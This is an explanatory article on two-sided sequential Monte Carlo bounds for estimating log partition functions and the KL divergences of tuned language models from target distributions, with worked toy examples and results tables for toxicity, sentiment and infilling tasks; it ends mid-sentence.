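# Two-sided sequential Monte Carlo bounds for judging language model inference, by Alireza Makhzani and coauthors

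## What is measured: the target distribution and a model's distance from it

Two-sided sequential Monte Carlo bounds measure how closely a language model's outputs follow a probability distribution that its developers have specified. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and multiplying these probabilities along an output gives the probability of the whole output. Developers rarely want this distribution unchanged, so they fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters with further training, or steer it during generation to make it produce more helpful answers, more positive reviews or, when they are looking for weaknesses, more harmful text. They can often write the distribution they want as a formula, but it is harder to tell whether the tuned model samples from it, because the formula contains a constant that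 nobody can compute directly.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) bound that constant between a lower and an upper estimate, which they use to work out the model's distance from its target. The paper's four authors, based at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, are Stephen Zhao and Rob Brekelmans (joint first authors) and Alireza Makhzani and Roger Grosse (joint senior authors). Most of the paper develops a sampling method. They describe the bounds as a "complementary application" of it, though the upper bound is, to their knowledge, new.

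Zhao and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. The conference programme lists it as an oral presentation, and it appears in volume 235 of the official proceedings. It won one of the ten Best Paper awards listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024), and one of the four that went to Vector researchers, according to the Vector Institute's *Vector researchers are presenting more than 50 papers at ICML 2024*.

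In their impact statement, the authors give safety as a motive for the work. They hope it will lead to better steering towards human preferences, more efficient automated red-teaming (the deliberate search for a model's bad behaviour), and a way to estimate or bound the probability of rare behaviours. They also warn that "a single sign change" turns a method for sampling harmless text into one for sampling harmful text, and that a malicious user with access to a model's weights could make that change. They expect the benefits to outweigh the misuse.

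### The target distribution

Call the pretrained model, before any tuning or steering, the base model, and write p0(s) for the probability that it produces the complete output s. A potential φ(s) is a non-negative score for a complete output. The target distribution σ reweights the base model by the potential:

σ(s) = p0(s) · φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s) · φ(s)

The sum runs over every possible output up to some maximum length. Each prompt has its own partition function, Z, which makes the target's probabilities add up to one. Z is also the average potential of the base model's outputs.

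Different potentials can represent a wide range of tasks. One option is an exponentiated reward, φ(s) = exp(β·r(s)), where r is a reward and β sets how strongly it counts. This gives the target of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on human preferences and then tune the language model to score well on it. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, a KL divergence, for drifting from the base model. KL(a||b) is the average of log(a/b) over samples from a, measured in natural-log units called nats, and is zero only when a and b are the same distribution.

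Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the optimum of this penalized objective is exactly the reweighted base model above. (Their β is the size of the penalty, so it is the inverse of the one used here.) For any tuned model q, the objective multiplied through by β satisfies

β·E_q[r] − KL(q||p0) = log Z − KL(q||σ)

where E_q is an average over the model's own samples. Since log Z does not depend on q, raising the left side means lowering the distance KL(q||σ), and the optimum is q = σ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents. Training can therefore ignore log Z altogether. Measurement can't: the left side of the equation is something a developer can estimate, but without log Z there is no telling how far it lies below its maximum.

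A classifier's probability also works as a potential. If φ(s) is the probability a classifier assigns to "toxic" for text s, then by Bayes' rule σ is the base model's distribution conditional on the label "toxic". Infilling, where the model must write text that leads into a fixed continuation, works the same way, with the continuation's probability as the potential.

A third kind of potential is an indicator, equal to 1 for outputs in some set and 0 for all others. Korbak and colleagues discuss a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. An indicator of curse-free text removes every output containing a curse and leaves the rest in their original proportions. With an indicator, Z is the probability that the base model's output falls in the set. An event that happens once in a million outputs has a log Z of about −13.8. A bound on log Z therefore bounds how often the base model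 produces outputs in the set, which is the point Makhzani and coauthors make about rare behaviours.

The sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 outputs of twenty tokens, and each would need its own base probability and potential. Averaging the potential over random outputs of the base model is feasible and correct in expectation, but it works badly when high potentials are rare. For the one-in-a-million event, most runs of a hundred thousand samples would contain no instance and would return an estimate of zero.

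### Two distances from the target

Suppose that q is a tuned model from which one can draw samples, and whose probability for any given output one can compute. Its distance from the target has two versions, depending on whose samples the average runs over:

KL(q||σ) = E_q[ log( q(s) / (p0(s)·φ(s)) ) ] + log Z

KL(σ||q) = E_σ[ log( (p0(s)·φ(s)) / q(s) ) ] − log Z

Everything inside the brackets can be computed for a single output, which leaves only log Z to estimate. Because log Z enters the two formulas with opposite signs, an estimate that is 0.3 nats too high makes the first divergence look 0.3 nats larger than it is and the second 0.3 nats smaller. The second formula also requires samples from the target, which are not always available.

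In a toy example with only two possible outputs, "ordinary" and "bad", the potential favours the bad output, as it would in red-teaming.

| Output | Base model p0 | Potential φ | p0 · φ | Target σ | Tuned model q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Here Z = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so log Z = −1.715. The target splits its probability evenly between the two outputs, while the tuned model almost never produces the bad one. For the first divergence, the average in brackets is 2.352, and adding log Z gives KL(q||σ) ≈ 0.64. For the second, the average is −0.100, and subtracting log Z gives KL(σ||q) ≈ 1.61.

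The gap between the two divergences widens quickly as the model becomes less likely to produce the bad output. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, KL(q||σ) rises only to 0.69, while KL(σ||q) rises to 3.91. At a probability of zero, KL(q||σ) is still 0.69, but KL(σ||q) is infinite. This happens because KL(q||σ) is an average over the model's own outputs, so an output the model never produces adds nothing to it. KL(σ||q) is an average over the target distribution, in which the bad output has probability one half.

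A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability, and a model that leaves one out is said to drop or miss it. This matters for RLHF because its objective minimizes KL(q||σ), which stays fairly small when the model drops a mode. Zhao and colleagues argue that an estimate of KL(σ||q) is particularly important for diagnosing dropped modes in models trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In a safety evaluation, for example, a model meant to sample a system's harmful outputs may have found one kind of harm and missed the rest.

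Developers already have checks that take less computation, the most obvious being average reward, but average reward does not measure a model's distance from the target distribution. In the toy case, the target has an average potential of 0.5. A model that always produces the bad output averages 0.9, so it scores higher than the target despite never producing the ordinary output. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output or outputs, even if the reward perfectly records human preferences and the training explores every possibility. Matching the target's average is not enough either, because with more than two outputs, many different distributions share the same average. Computing the target's average also requires samples from the target.

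Reading a handful of outputs doesn't help much. Ten samples from the tuned model in the table will contain no bad output about 90% of the time, and each of the ten will be a legitimate sample from the target. The model's error is in the proportions of its outputs, and a reader who doesn't know Z doesn't know what proportions to expect.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a target that fails to capture what people want from a model that fails to reach its target. The two divergences measure only the second failure, so they can't be used to judge the choice of potential.

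### From importance weights to twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The bounds rest on estimates of Z, and the simplest such estimate draws outputs from a distribution that is easy to sample and corrects for the mismatch. The distribution that supplies the samples is the proposal, again written q, since a tuned model can play the part. Each sample gets an importance weight

w(s) = p0(s) · φ(s) / q(s)

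The average weight under the proposal is Z, because q(s) cancels and leaves the sum of p0·φ. This requires the proposal to give some probability to every output the target can produce. Simple importance sampling (SIS) draws K complete outputs and averages their weights. Picking one of the K outputs with probability proportional to its weight also gives an approximate sample from the target.

The estimate is right on average for any such proposal, but nearly every individual estimate may be wrong. With the tuned model from the table as proposal, an ordinary output has weight 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.09 and a bad one has weight 0.09/0.01 = 9. Ten samples usually contain only ordinary outputs, which gives an estimate of about 0.09, half the true value of Z. If one of the ten is bad, the estimate jumps to 0.98, more than five times too high. If the proposal equals the target, every weight is exactly Z and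 one sample is enough.

SIS also wastes effort on long outputs, since it weighs them only once they are complete. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows K partial outputs side by side, one token at a time, and redistributes effort along the way. At each step it does the following:

1. It extends each partial output by one token from the proposal.
2. It computes an incremental weight for each.
3. It resamples: it draws K partial outputs from the current K, with replacement and in proportion to weight, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

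Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with book reviews and a potential that rewards positive sentiment. SIS identifies a negative review only once it is complete, while SMC can drop it after a few words and continue from a copy of a better one.

To do so, SMC needs a score for unfinished text, and the potential applies only to finished text. A twist function ψ fills the gap. For a partial output it estimates the potential that the completions will have on average, if the base model writes them. The ideal twist is exactly that expected future potential (up to a constant factor at each position). Writing s_t for the token at position t and s_1:t for the text up to and including it, the incremental weight is

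w_t = [ p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) / q(s_t | s_1:t−1) ] · [ ψ(s_1:t) / ψ(s_1:t−1) ]

The first factor corrects for the proposal, and the second rises when the new token improves the text's prospects. At the last token, the true potential φ replaces the twist in the numerator. Multiplying the incremental weights along one output, without resampling, cancels the intermediate twists and leaves the ordinary importance weight.

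With resampling, the estimate of Z is the product of the average incremental weights at each step, where each average is taken over K weights. Its mean equals Z whatever the twists are, because the final step uses the true potential. Bad twists make the estimate vary more, and they can cause resampling to discard partial outputs that would have ended well.

Twists can also improve the proposal. The twist-induced proposal multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate next token by the twist of the resulting text, then renormalizes. This is feasible because the normalization sums over one vocabulary instead of all possible outputs. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for given twists, this proposal minimizes the variance of the one-step weights. At the last token they substitute a learned approximation of φ, because scoring every candidate with a separate reward model or classifier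 could take a lot of computation.

In the toy case, suppose the first token determines the output. The ideal twist after that token is then 0.1 or 0.9. The twist-induced proposal gives the two outputs equal weights, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, so it samples each with probability 0.5 and matches the target exactly. Every sample now has the weight 0.09/0.5 = 0.18, which is Z, so a single draw is enough to compute Z exactly.

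The ideal twist is impractical to compute because it requires summing over all completions, the same kind of sum that makes Z impractical to compute. Zhao and colleagues train neural networks to approximate it. Even an imperfect twist-induced proposal has a computable probability for every output, so it can serve as q in both divergence formulas, just like a fine-tuned model. The output of SMC with resampling can't be used this way, because its probability depends on everything that might have happened to the other K − 1 partial outputs. The only practical way to gauge its distance from the target is the gap between the bounds.

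## Bounding the partition function from below and from above

SMC's estimate of Z is right on average, but the divergence formulas need log Z, and taking the logarithm of a noisy estimate introduces a bias. Fortunately the direction of the bias is known. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of the logs is never larger than the log of the average (Jensen's inequality). With Ẑ for the estimate from one SMC run,

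E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

Averaging log Ẑ over many runs therefore gives a lower bound on log Z. The bound is tight if the estimates barely vary, and loose if most of them are far too small and a rare one is far too large.

Upper bounds are harder to get. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain the intuition in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. One can bound Z from below by finding some regions where the target has a lot of probability, but to bound it from above, one has to show that there are no others. Samples from an imperfect proposal can't rule out high-probability regions that the proposal never reaches. Grosse and his coauthors get around this with an exact target sample, meaning an output drawn from the target distribution itself. Zhao and colleagues also use such samples, but in a different way.

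### Planting an exact sample in a run

Their Proposition 5.1 states both bounds:

E_ordinary[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z ≤ E_planted[log Ẑ]

The formula for Ẑ is the same on both sides, and only the runs differ. The left-hand average is over ordinary SMC runs, and the right-hand one is over runs in which one of the K outputs is an exact target sample (call these planted runs). Algorithm 2 in the paper's appendix produces a planted run as follows:

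1. Take one exact target sample, and pick one of the K slots at random to hold it.
2. At each position, give that slot the exact sample's next token. Draw the next token in the other K − 1 slots from the proposal.
3. Compute the incremental weights of all K partial outputs in the usual way.
4. When resampling, pick a new slot at random and put the exact sample's text so far into it. Fill the other K − 1 slots by drawing from all K partial outputs in proportion to their weights.
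5. After the last token, multiply the average weights to get Ẑ.

In step 4, the exact sample can also be drawn for the remaining slots like any other partial output, so it may gain extra copies if its weight is high. The proposal generates the next tokens of those copies, which may then differ from the original. The exact sample is treated differently only in that one copy is always kept, however low its weight. An exact sample with a low weight early on and a high weight at the end therefore stays in the set, and its final weight enters the estimate.

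### Why the planted average is an upper bound

The proof treats a whole run as a single random object S, made up of every token in every slot and every resampling choice. Ordinary SMC produces S with probability q_SMC(S), and Algorithm 2 produces it with probability σ_SMC(S). The rest of the proof follows from the ratio of these two probabilities.

The ratio is easiest to see for SIS, which has no resampling along the way. An ordinary run draws K complete outputs independently, so its probability is the product q(s¹)·q(s²)···q(s^K). A planted run replaces one of these factors by the target's probability σ, in a slot picked at random. Dividing the planted probability by the ordinary one gives

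(1/K) Σ σ(s^k) / q(s^k) = (1/K) Σ w(s^k) / Z = Ẑ / Z

since σ is p0·φ/Z and the importance weight w is p0·φ/q.

With resampling there is more to keep track of, but the answer is the same. The K − 1 other slots follow identical rules in both kinds of run, so their probabilities cancel. What remains is the line of descent of a single output s through T token positions. In a planted run it has probability σ(s)·(1/K)^T, because the exact sample comes from the target and its slots are random. In an ordinary run, each position contributes the proposal's probability for the token, times the probability that resampling picks that slot, which is the slot's weight divided by the sum of all K weights. In the ratio, these T sums move to the numerator and combine with the factors of 1/K into the T average weights, whose product is Ẑ. The weights along the line of descent multiply to the ordinary importance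 weight of s, which cancels against σ(s)/q(s) and leaves 1/Z. So again

σ_SMC(S) / q_SMC(S) = Ẑ(S) / Z

Planted runs are ordinary runs with their frequencies scaled in proportion to their estimates of Z. A run that estimates twice the true Z is twice as common among planted runs as among ordinary ones, and a run that estimates a tenth of Z is a tenth as common. Planted runs therefore overestimate log Z on average.

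To get the exact size of the error, take logs and rearrange:

log Ẑ(S) = log Z + log( σ_SMC(S) / q_SMC(S) )

The last term averages −KL(q_SMC||σ_SMC) over ordinary runs and +KL(σ_SMC||q_SMC) over planted runs. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the average log estimate is a lower bound on log Z over ordinary runs and an upper bound over planted runs. The gap in each case is the corresponding KL divergence between distributions over whole runs.

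This last step works for any two distributions whose ratio is an estimate of Z divided by Z itself, not just those used in SMC. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which Makhzani and Grosse coauthored, presents it as a general recipe. A shorter version of that paper appeared in 2022. The proof of Proposition 5.1 applies this recipe to the SMC ratio.

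### The bounds in the toy case

In the two-output example, with SIS and the base model as the proposal, the importance weight is just the potential, which is 0.1 for the ordinary output and 0.9 for the bad one. With K = 1, an ordinary run draws the ordinary output 90% of the time, so the lower bound is 0.9·log 0.1 + 0.1·log 0.9 = −2.083. A planted run contains only the exact sample, which is equally likely to be either output, so the upper bound is 0.5·log 0.1 + 0.5·log 0.9 = −1.204. The true value, −1.715, lies between them.

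With K = 2 there are three kinds of run:

| Outputs in the run | Ẑ | log Ẑ | Probability, ordinary run | Probability, planted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| One of each | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Two bad | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of log Ẑ | | | −1.991 | −1.388 |

Each planted probability is the ordinary probability multiplied by Ẑ/0.18. For example, the probability of two bad outputs rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The second sample narrows the interval from 0.88 nats to 0.60.

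The bounds converge as K grows, for any proposal that can produce everything the target can, but the upper bound may fall slowly. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that in SIS, going from one sample to K lowers the upper bound by at most log K. This limit matters a great deal for rare events, such as the earlier one-in-a-million event, with an indicator as the potential and the base model as the proposal. The exact sample always has weight 1, so the average of the K weights is at least 1/K, and the upper bound cannot fall below −log K. With a thousand samples, the bound is about −6.9, which shows only that the event happens at most about once in a thousand outputs. Reaching the true value of −13.8 would take more than a million samples.

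Resampling relaxes this limit, because SMC averages K weights at every step instead of once, and each average can reduce the gap by up to log K. A better proposal helps more directly. With a single sample, the upper bound exceeds log Z by KL(σ||q), so the gap is already small when the proposal q is close to the target σ. If the two are equal, both bounds are exact at K = 1.

### What the gap implies about the sampler

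The interval's total width is computable and equals the sum of the two KL divergences between ordinary and planted runs. But without knowing log Z, nobody can tell how much of the interval lies below it and how much above.

That sum also limits how far SMC's output is from the target. An SMC run with K outputs returns one of them as its approximate target sample. In ordinary runs, the returned output follows whatever distribution the sampler has. In planted runs, it is the exact sample and so follows the target. By the data processing inequality, discarding information never increases a KL divergence, and keeping one output out of a whole run discards a great deal. The divergences between returned outputs are therefore no larger than those between runs:

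KL(q_out||σ) + KL(σ||q_out) ≤ upper bound − lower bound

Here q_out is the distribution of the returned output. The left side is the symmetrized KL divergence, the sum of both directions.

In the toy case with K = 2, SIS returns the bad output with probability 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.172 under q_out, compared with 0.5 under the target. The symmetrized divergence between these two output distributions is 0.52 nats, and the interval is 0.60 nats wide. A narrow interval is thus good evidence that the sampler is accurate, but a wide one doesn't prove that it is inaccurate, because the distributions over whole runs can differ more than the distributions over outputs.

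### Why a single run is not a bound

Both inequalities in Proposition 5.1 hold on average, so an estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value. Statisticians call such estimates stochastic bounds. Grosse and colleagues require that a stochastic lower bound not exceed the true value on average and that large overestimates be rare.

The second property follows from Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative quantity is at least a times its mean is at most 1/a. The mean of Ẑ over ordinary runs is Z, so with a = e^b, an ordinary run overestimates log Z by b nats or more with probability at most e^(−b). The same argument applies to 1/Ẑ, whose mean over planted runs is at most 1/Z, so a planted run underestimates log Z by b nats or more with probability at most e^(−b) as well. This bound is below 0.7% for errors of five nats or more, but it is much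 weaker for errors of one nat or more, at 37%.

Small errors on the wrong side can be common. With K = 1 in the toy case, 10% of ordinary runs draw the bad output and overestimate log Z by 1.61 nats, where Markov's inequality allows up to 20%. Of the planted runs, 50% contain the ordinary output and underestimate log Z by 0.59 nats, where the inequality allows up to 56%.

In the toy case, the tuned model is 0.64 nats from its target in one direction and 1.61 in the other, so an error of one nat in log Z would make either number useless. Grosse and his coauthors regard an error of a few nats as unimportant for their purpose, which is to compare statistical models by how well they explain a dataset. Here, one has to average log Ẑ over enough runs to make the remaining sampling error small.

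The guarantee for planted runs also requires an exact sample. If the planted output comes from a sampler that never reaches the bad mode, every run with K = 1 gives log 0.1 = −2.303. This supposed upper bound is below both the true value and the lower bound of −2.083. Grosse and colleagues warn of the same failure in an older method, the harmonic mean estimator, which can underestimate log Z if its samples are approximate and miss an important mode.

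### Is the SMC upper bound new?

The idea of bounding log Z between a forward estimate and one that starts from an exact sample predates the paper. Roger Grosse, one of the paper's authors, helped introduce it in 2015 under the name bidirectional Monte Carlo. He and his coauthors applied it to the marginal likelihood, the probability that a statistical model assigns to a dataset, which is also a partition function. Their main tool was annealed importance sampling (AIS), which moves a sample from an easy distribution to the target in a series of small steps and accumulates a weight along the way. AIS gives a stochastic lower bound when run forwards and a stochastic upper bound when run backwards from an exact sample.

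They also described an upper bound from SMC in 2015, but their algorithm differs from Algorithm 2. Their "sequential harmonic mean estimator" starts from exact samples given the full dataset and removes one observation at a time. It resamples in proportion to the reciprocals of the weights and combines the weights by harmonic means. Algorithm 2 runs forwards, needs one exact sample for all K slots, resamples in proportion to the weights and uses ordinary averages.

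The SIS version of the upper bound isn't new either. The authors credit it to Sobolev and Vetrov (2019) and to the earlier work by Brekelmans and coauthors. They claim novelty for the version with resampling.

*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) is a closer precedent, which Zhao and colleagues do not cite. It introduced the auxiliary inference divergence estimator, an algorithm that estimates the symmetrized KL divergence between the outputs of the sampler under evaluation and those of a trusted "gold standard" sampler. The algorithm estimates the probability that SMC returns a given output by reconstructing a run that could have led to it. The reconstruction keeps the given output at every resampling step and lets the other K − 1 particles evolve as usual. If the given output is an exact target sample, the reconstructed run is a planted run.

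One of their experiments shows what such runs add to a lower bound. They used two importance samplers to approximate a target with two modes. One sampler had a broad proposal that covered both modes, and the other had a proposal that missed one. Judged by its log Z estimates alone, the second sampler seemed to have nearly converged, but AIDE's divergence estimate showed that it had not.

The same thing happens in the toy case if the proposal is a tuned model that produces the bad output once in ten thousand samples. With K = 10, nearly every ordinary run contains only ordinary outputs, and the lower bound is −2.40. Doubling K changes it by less than 0.01, so the estimate appears to have converged even though it is 0.69 nats too low. But half of the planted runs contain the bad output, which has a weight of 900, so the upper bound is about +1.05. The gap of almost 3.5 nats between the bounds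 clearly shows that something is wrong.

Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka found a similar weakness in a check based on a summary statistic. When they compared samplers for a clustering problem by the average number of clusters, a sampler that ignored the data looked accurate. AIDE clearly showed that it was inaccurate.

How close is AIDE to the two-sided bounds? Suppose that the gold standard is an exact sampler and that AIDE reconstructs one run per output. Its estimate of the probability that SMC returns s is then p0(s)·φ(s)/Ẑ, where Ẑ comes from the reconstructed run. For the exact sampler it can use p0(s)·φ(s), which is the target probability up to the constant Z. AIDE averages the log of the ratio between the two. On the gold standard's outputs this is

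log( p0(s)·φ(s) / (p0(s)·φ(s)/Ẑ) ) = log Ẑ

and on SMC's own outputs, where the ratio is the other way up, it is −log Ẑ. The result is the average of log Ẑ over planted runs minus its average over ordinary runs, which is exactly the upper bound minus the lower bound. The appendix to AIDE even describes the estimate as the difference between an upper and a lower quantity, and with these settings the upper quantity is a bound on log Z.

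The claim of novelty therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Proposition 5.1 states the upper bound from SMC with resampling as a standalone result about log Z, which none of these earlier papers does. But AIDE already included the underlying computation seven years earlier, and the SMC literature is large enough that an explicit statement may exist elsewhere.

Having the two bounds separately, and not only their difference, is still useful in practice. For a tuned model whose output probabilities are computable, the symmetrized divergence doesn't require log Z, because the constant cancels in the sum of KL(q||σ) and KL(σ||q). For the tuned model in the toy case, the sum is 2.352 − 0.100 = 2.25 nats, which anyone with exact target samples could estimate directly. Finding each divergence separately does require log Z, and an imbalance between the two points to a missing mode.

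## Measuring tuned and steered models: the procedure and the results

The two divergence estimates can be no more accurate than the estimate of log Z they use, so Zhao and colleagues tested how closely the bounds converge for a rare event before comparing any models.

### Testing the bounds on a rare event

The base model was TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes simple children's stories. It continued the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a" by ten tokens. The potential was 1 if a classifier rated the text more than 99% likely to be toxic, and 0 otherwise. Finding one such text can take hundreds of thousands of draws from the base model, so log Z is around −12 or −13. The results for each sampler and each K are averages over 20 runs, and every planted run used a different exact sample.

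SIS with the base model as proposal generally found no qualifying text. Because log 0 is not finite, the authors added 10^−16 to the indicator, so a run without a hit gives log Ẑ ≈ −36.8. The lower bound stayed near that value, which reflects only the added constant. SMC did better with the same proposal because resampling with learned twists copied the partial stories that were turning toxic. The gap between the bounds closed, but only at large K. With the twist-induced proposal, the gap closed at a K orders of magnitude smaller.

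When the base model proposes tokens, one that leads towards toxic text has to turn up by chance before resampling can copy it, whereas the twist-induced proposal makes such tokens more likely to be proposed. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound for SMC that fits this result. The number of partial outputs their bound requires for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token above the proposal's. They note that building accurate twists into the proposal brings this factor close to 1.

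Resampling neither helped nor hurt with the twist-induced proposal. It had little to correct because, until the last token, the incremental weight under this proposal doesn't depend on the token just drawn, and with ideal twists it is the same for every partial output.

The authors used the older SIS bounds for all the divergences below because SIS was about as tight as SMC and simpler to run. The paper's comparisons of models therefore don't use its new SMC upper bound.

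### From bounds to divergences

For two of their three tasks, Zhao and colleagues estimated the divergences as follows:

1. Train each of six methods from five random seeds.
2. For each trained model, compute the lower and upper bounds with K = 500. Repeat this four times and average the midpoints.
3. Take the median of these estimates across all methods and seeds, and use it as the value of log Z for every model.
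4. Draw 2,000 outputs from each model and average log(q/(p0·φ)) over them. Call the result A.
5. Average log((p0·φ)/q) over 2,000 exact target samples. Call the result B.

Apart from sampling noise, a midpoint is off by at most half the width of its interval. The median keeps a few models with loose bounds from distorting the shared value. With A and B, the two formulas for the divergences become

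KL(q||σ) = A + log Z

KL(σ||q) = B − log Z

Because log Z cancels in their sum, A + B, the bounds are needed only to split the total between the two directions.

The total also equals the width of the interval that SIS gives with K = 1 and the model as its proposal. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, derives the same identity for the log probability of a text.

If the shared estimate of log Z is too high by δ, every model's KL(q||σ) comes out δ too high and its KL(σ||q) δ too low. The authors remark that such inaccuracies "would only affect the absolute values" of the divergences and not the differences between methods, which is true when the methods are compared in the same direction. But for a single model, the difference between the two directions shifts by 2δ, and that difference is supposed to reveal a missing mode.

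However, imbalances can safely be compared between models, because an error in the shared log Z cannot explain why KL(σ||q) exceeds KL(q||σ) by more for one model than for another.

A and B still have sampling error. Makhzani and coauthors estimate that their 95% confidence intervals are generally 0.05 to 0.10 nats, and they think errors above 0.10 nats are unlikely. Rare outputs can make such averages much noisier. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews occasionally wrote a negative one that had been highly probable before tuning. For some prompts, these few samples gave the divergence estimates a high standard deviation.

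### Six ways to train a sampler

Two of the six methods train the model that generates the text:

- **PPO** minimizes KL(q||σ), using samples from the model it is training.
- **DPG** (distributional policy gradient) minimizes KL(σ||q) by raising the probability of target samples.

The other four train a twist function, and the authors then measure the twist-induced proposal:

- **CTL** (contrastive twist learning) is the paper's own method. At each position, it raises the twist on partial outputs from the target and lowers it on partial outputs from the distribution that the current twists define. This minimizes a separate divergence of the KL(σ||q) type for every position.
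- **Soft-RL twists** come from a squared-error loss that makes each twist agree with the average twist one token later, where the base model picks the token.
- **SIXO** (smoothing inference with twisted objectives) trains a classifier to tell the target's partial outputs from the base model's. As *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) explains, the log-odds of the best possible classifier recover the logarithm of the ideal twist.
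- **FUDGE** trains a classifier to predict, from a partial output, whether the text will have the desired property once the base model has completed it.

To keep the networks' capacity equal, Zhao and colleagues used PPO and DPG to learn an adjustment to the base model's log-probabilities instead of fine-tuning the whole model.

### The three comparisons

The toxicity task again used TinyStories, now with 20 tokens. The potential was the classifier's probability of "toxic" rather than an indicator, because an indicator gives no training signal until sampling produces a qualifying text. For sentiment, GPT2-Medium continued "I bought this" with ten tokens, and the potential was the probability of a one-star rating under a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. For infilling, TinyStories generated 15 tokens leading into ten given ones. Each cell gives KL(q||σ) / KL(σ||q) in nats, averaged over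 five seeds.

| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| Soft-RL twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |

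On toxicity, PPO has the lowest KL(q||σ) and CTL the lowest KL(σ||q), consistent with the divergence each method minimizes. PPO beats DPG on KL(q||σ) by only 0.11 nats, about the size of the sampling error. It is more clearly worse on KL(σ||q), at 1.32 against 1.12 for DPG and 1.07 for CTL.

A bad estimate of log Z probably doesn't explain the imbalance in PPO's results. If the shared value were 0.17 nats too low, PPO's true divergences would both be 1.15. But that value is the midpoint of the bounds, so an error that large requires an interval at least 0.34 nats wide, and the authors describe their bounds as generally tight. The same error would also make CTL's true divergences 1.28 and 0.90, so PPO would still lean more than CTL towards missing parts of the target.

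A model with a divergence of 1.32 nats could still rarely produce stories that are common in the target. If a kind of story makes up half of the target, the data processing inequality guarantees only that PPO's model produces it at least 1.8% of the time, and CTL's at least 3.0%. These are worst cases, and the divergence doesn't identify which stories are under-represented, if any are. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the same weakness affects GRPO, a variant of PPO for training reasoning models, because it minimizes the same direction of the divergence.

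CTL and DPG are effectively tied on this task. They differ by 0.05 nats in KL(σ||q) and 0.02 nats in the other direction, both within the sampling error. The ranges across seeds for KL(σ||q), 1.07 ± 0.02 and 1.12 ± 0.03, just touch.

**Sentiment.** CTL is lowest in both directions, 0.17 and 0.10 nats below DPG, or 0.27 in total, so its advantage is probably real. PPO is highest in both, even in the direction it minimizes, but its results varied widely between seeds, with 95% intervals of ±0.31 and ±0.20, compared with at most ±0.04 for CTL and DPG.

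PPO's imbalance is also reversed here, with KL(q||σ) the larger divergence. KL(q||σ) is larger for all six methods, by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, and an overestimate of log Z would produce this pattern. An error of 0.07 nats would be enough to explain most of it. The sentiment results therefore provide no evidence that PPO drops modes.

For infilling, each continuation defines its own target and its own Z, so the authors changed the procedure and averaged over 2,000 continuations, with one model sample and one exact target sample for each. They estimated the average log Z only once, from 1,000 continuations with K = 500, using the DPG model because it had the lowest divergences. The sampling error is 0.20 to 0.30 nats, which is larger than before, but most of the differences are far larger than this error.

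DPG has by far the lowest KL divergence in both directions. PPO and CTL have nearly the same total, 33.4 and 32.8 nats, but it is divided very differently between the two directions. PPO is second-best on KL(q||σ) but only fourth on KL(σ||q), which again fits its training objective.

KL(q||σ) is the larger of the two KL divergences for all six methods, often by a factor of two or more. A likely reason is that an infill that doesn't fit makes the ten given tokens extremely improbable, so each such output adds many nats to the average over the model's own samples.

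In an example from the appendix, the text had to lead into "others and make them feel safe". DPG's infill ended with "Mia loved to help", which fits. SIXO's ended with "She always helped her" and CTL's with "Mia liked to", and neither fits.

The paper also reports a much easier version, with two tokens leading into one. DPG reached 0.16 / 0.14 and CTL 0.47 / 0.25. PPO got 0.52 / 1.09 and was the only method whose second number, KL(σ||q), was larger than its first, although that number varied widely between seeds (±0.34).

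### Exact training samples and the ranking

DPG's advantage on infilling may come from its training data. The methods that learn from target samples had exact samples for this task, but only approximate ones for toxicity and sentiment, drawn from the current model with importance weights. DPG can use exact samples directly, while CTL also needs samples from the distribution its twists define, and those remain approximate. PPO uses no target samples.

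Infilling differs from the other tasks in more than its training samples, however, so a cleaner test is to change only the samples. Zhao and colleagues did this for four methods, giving each the same number of exact or approximate samples:

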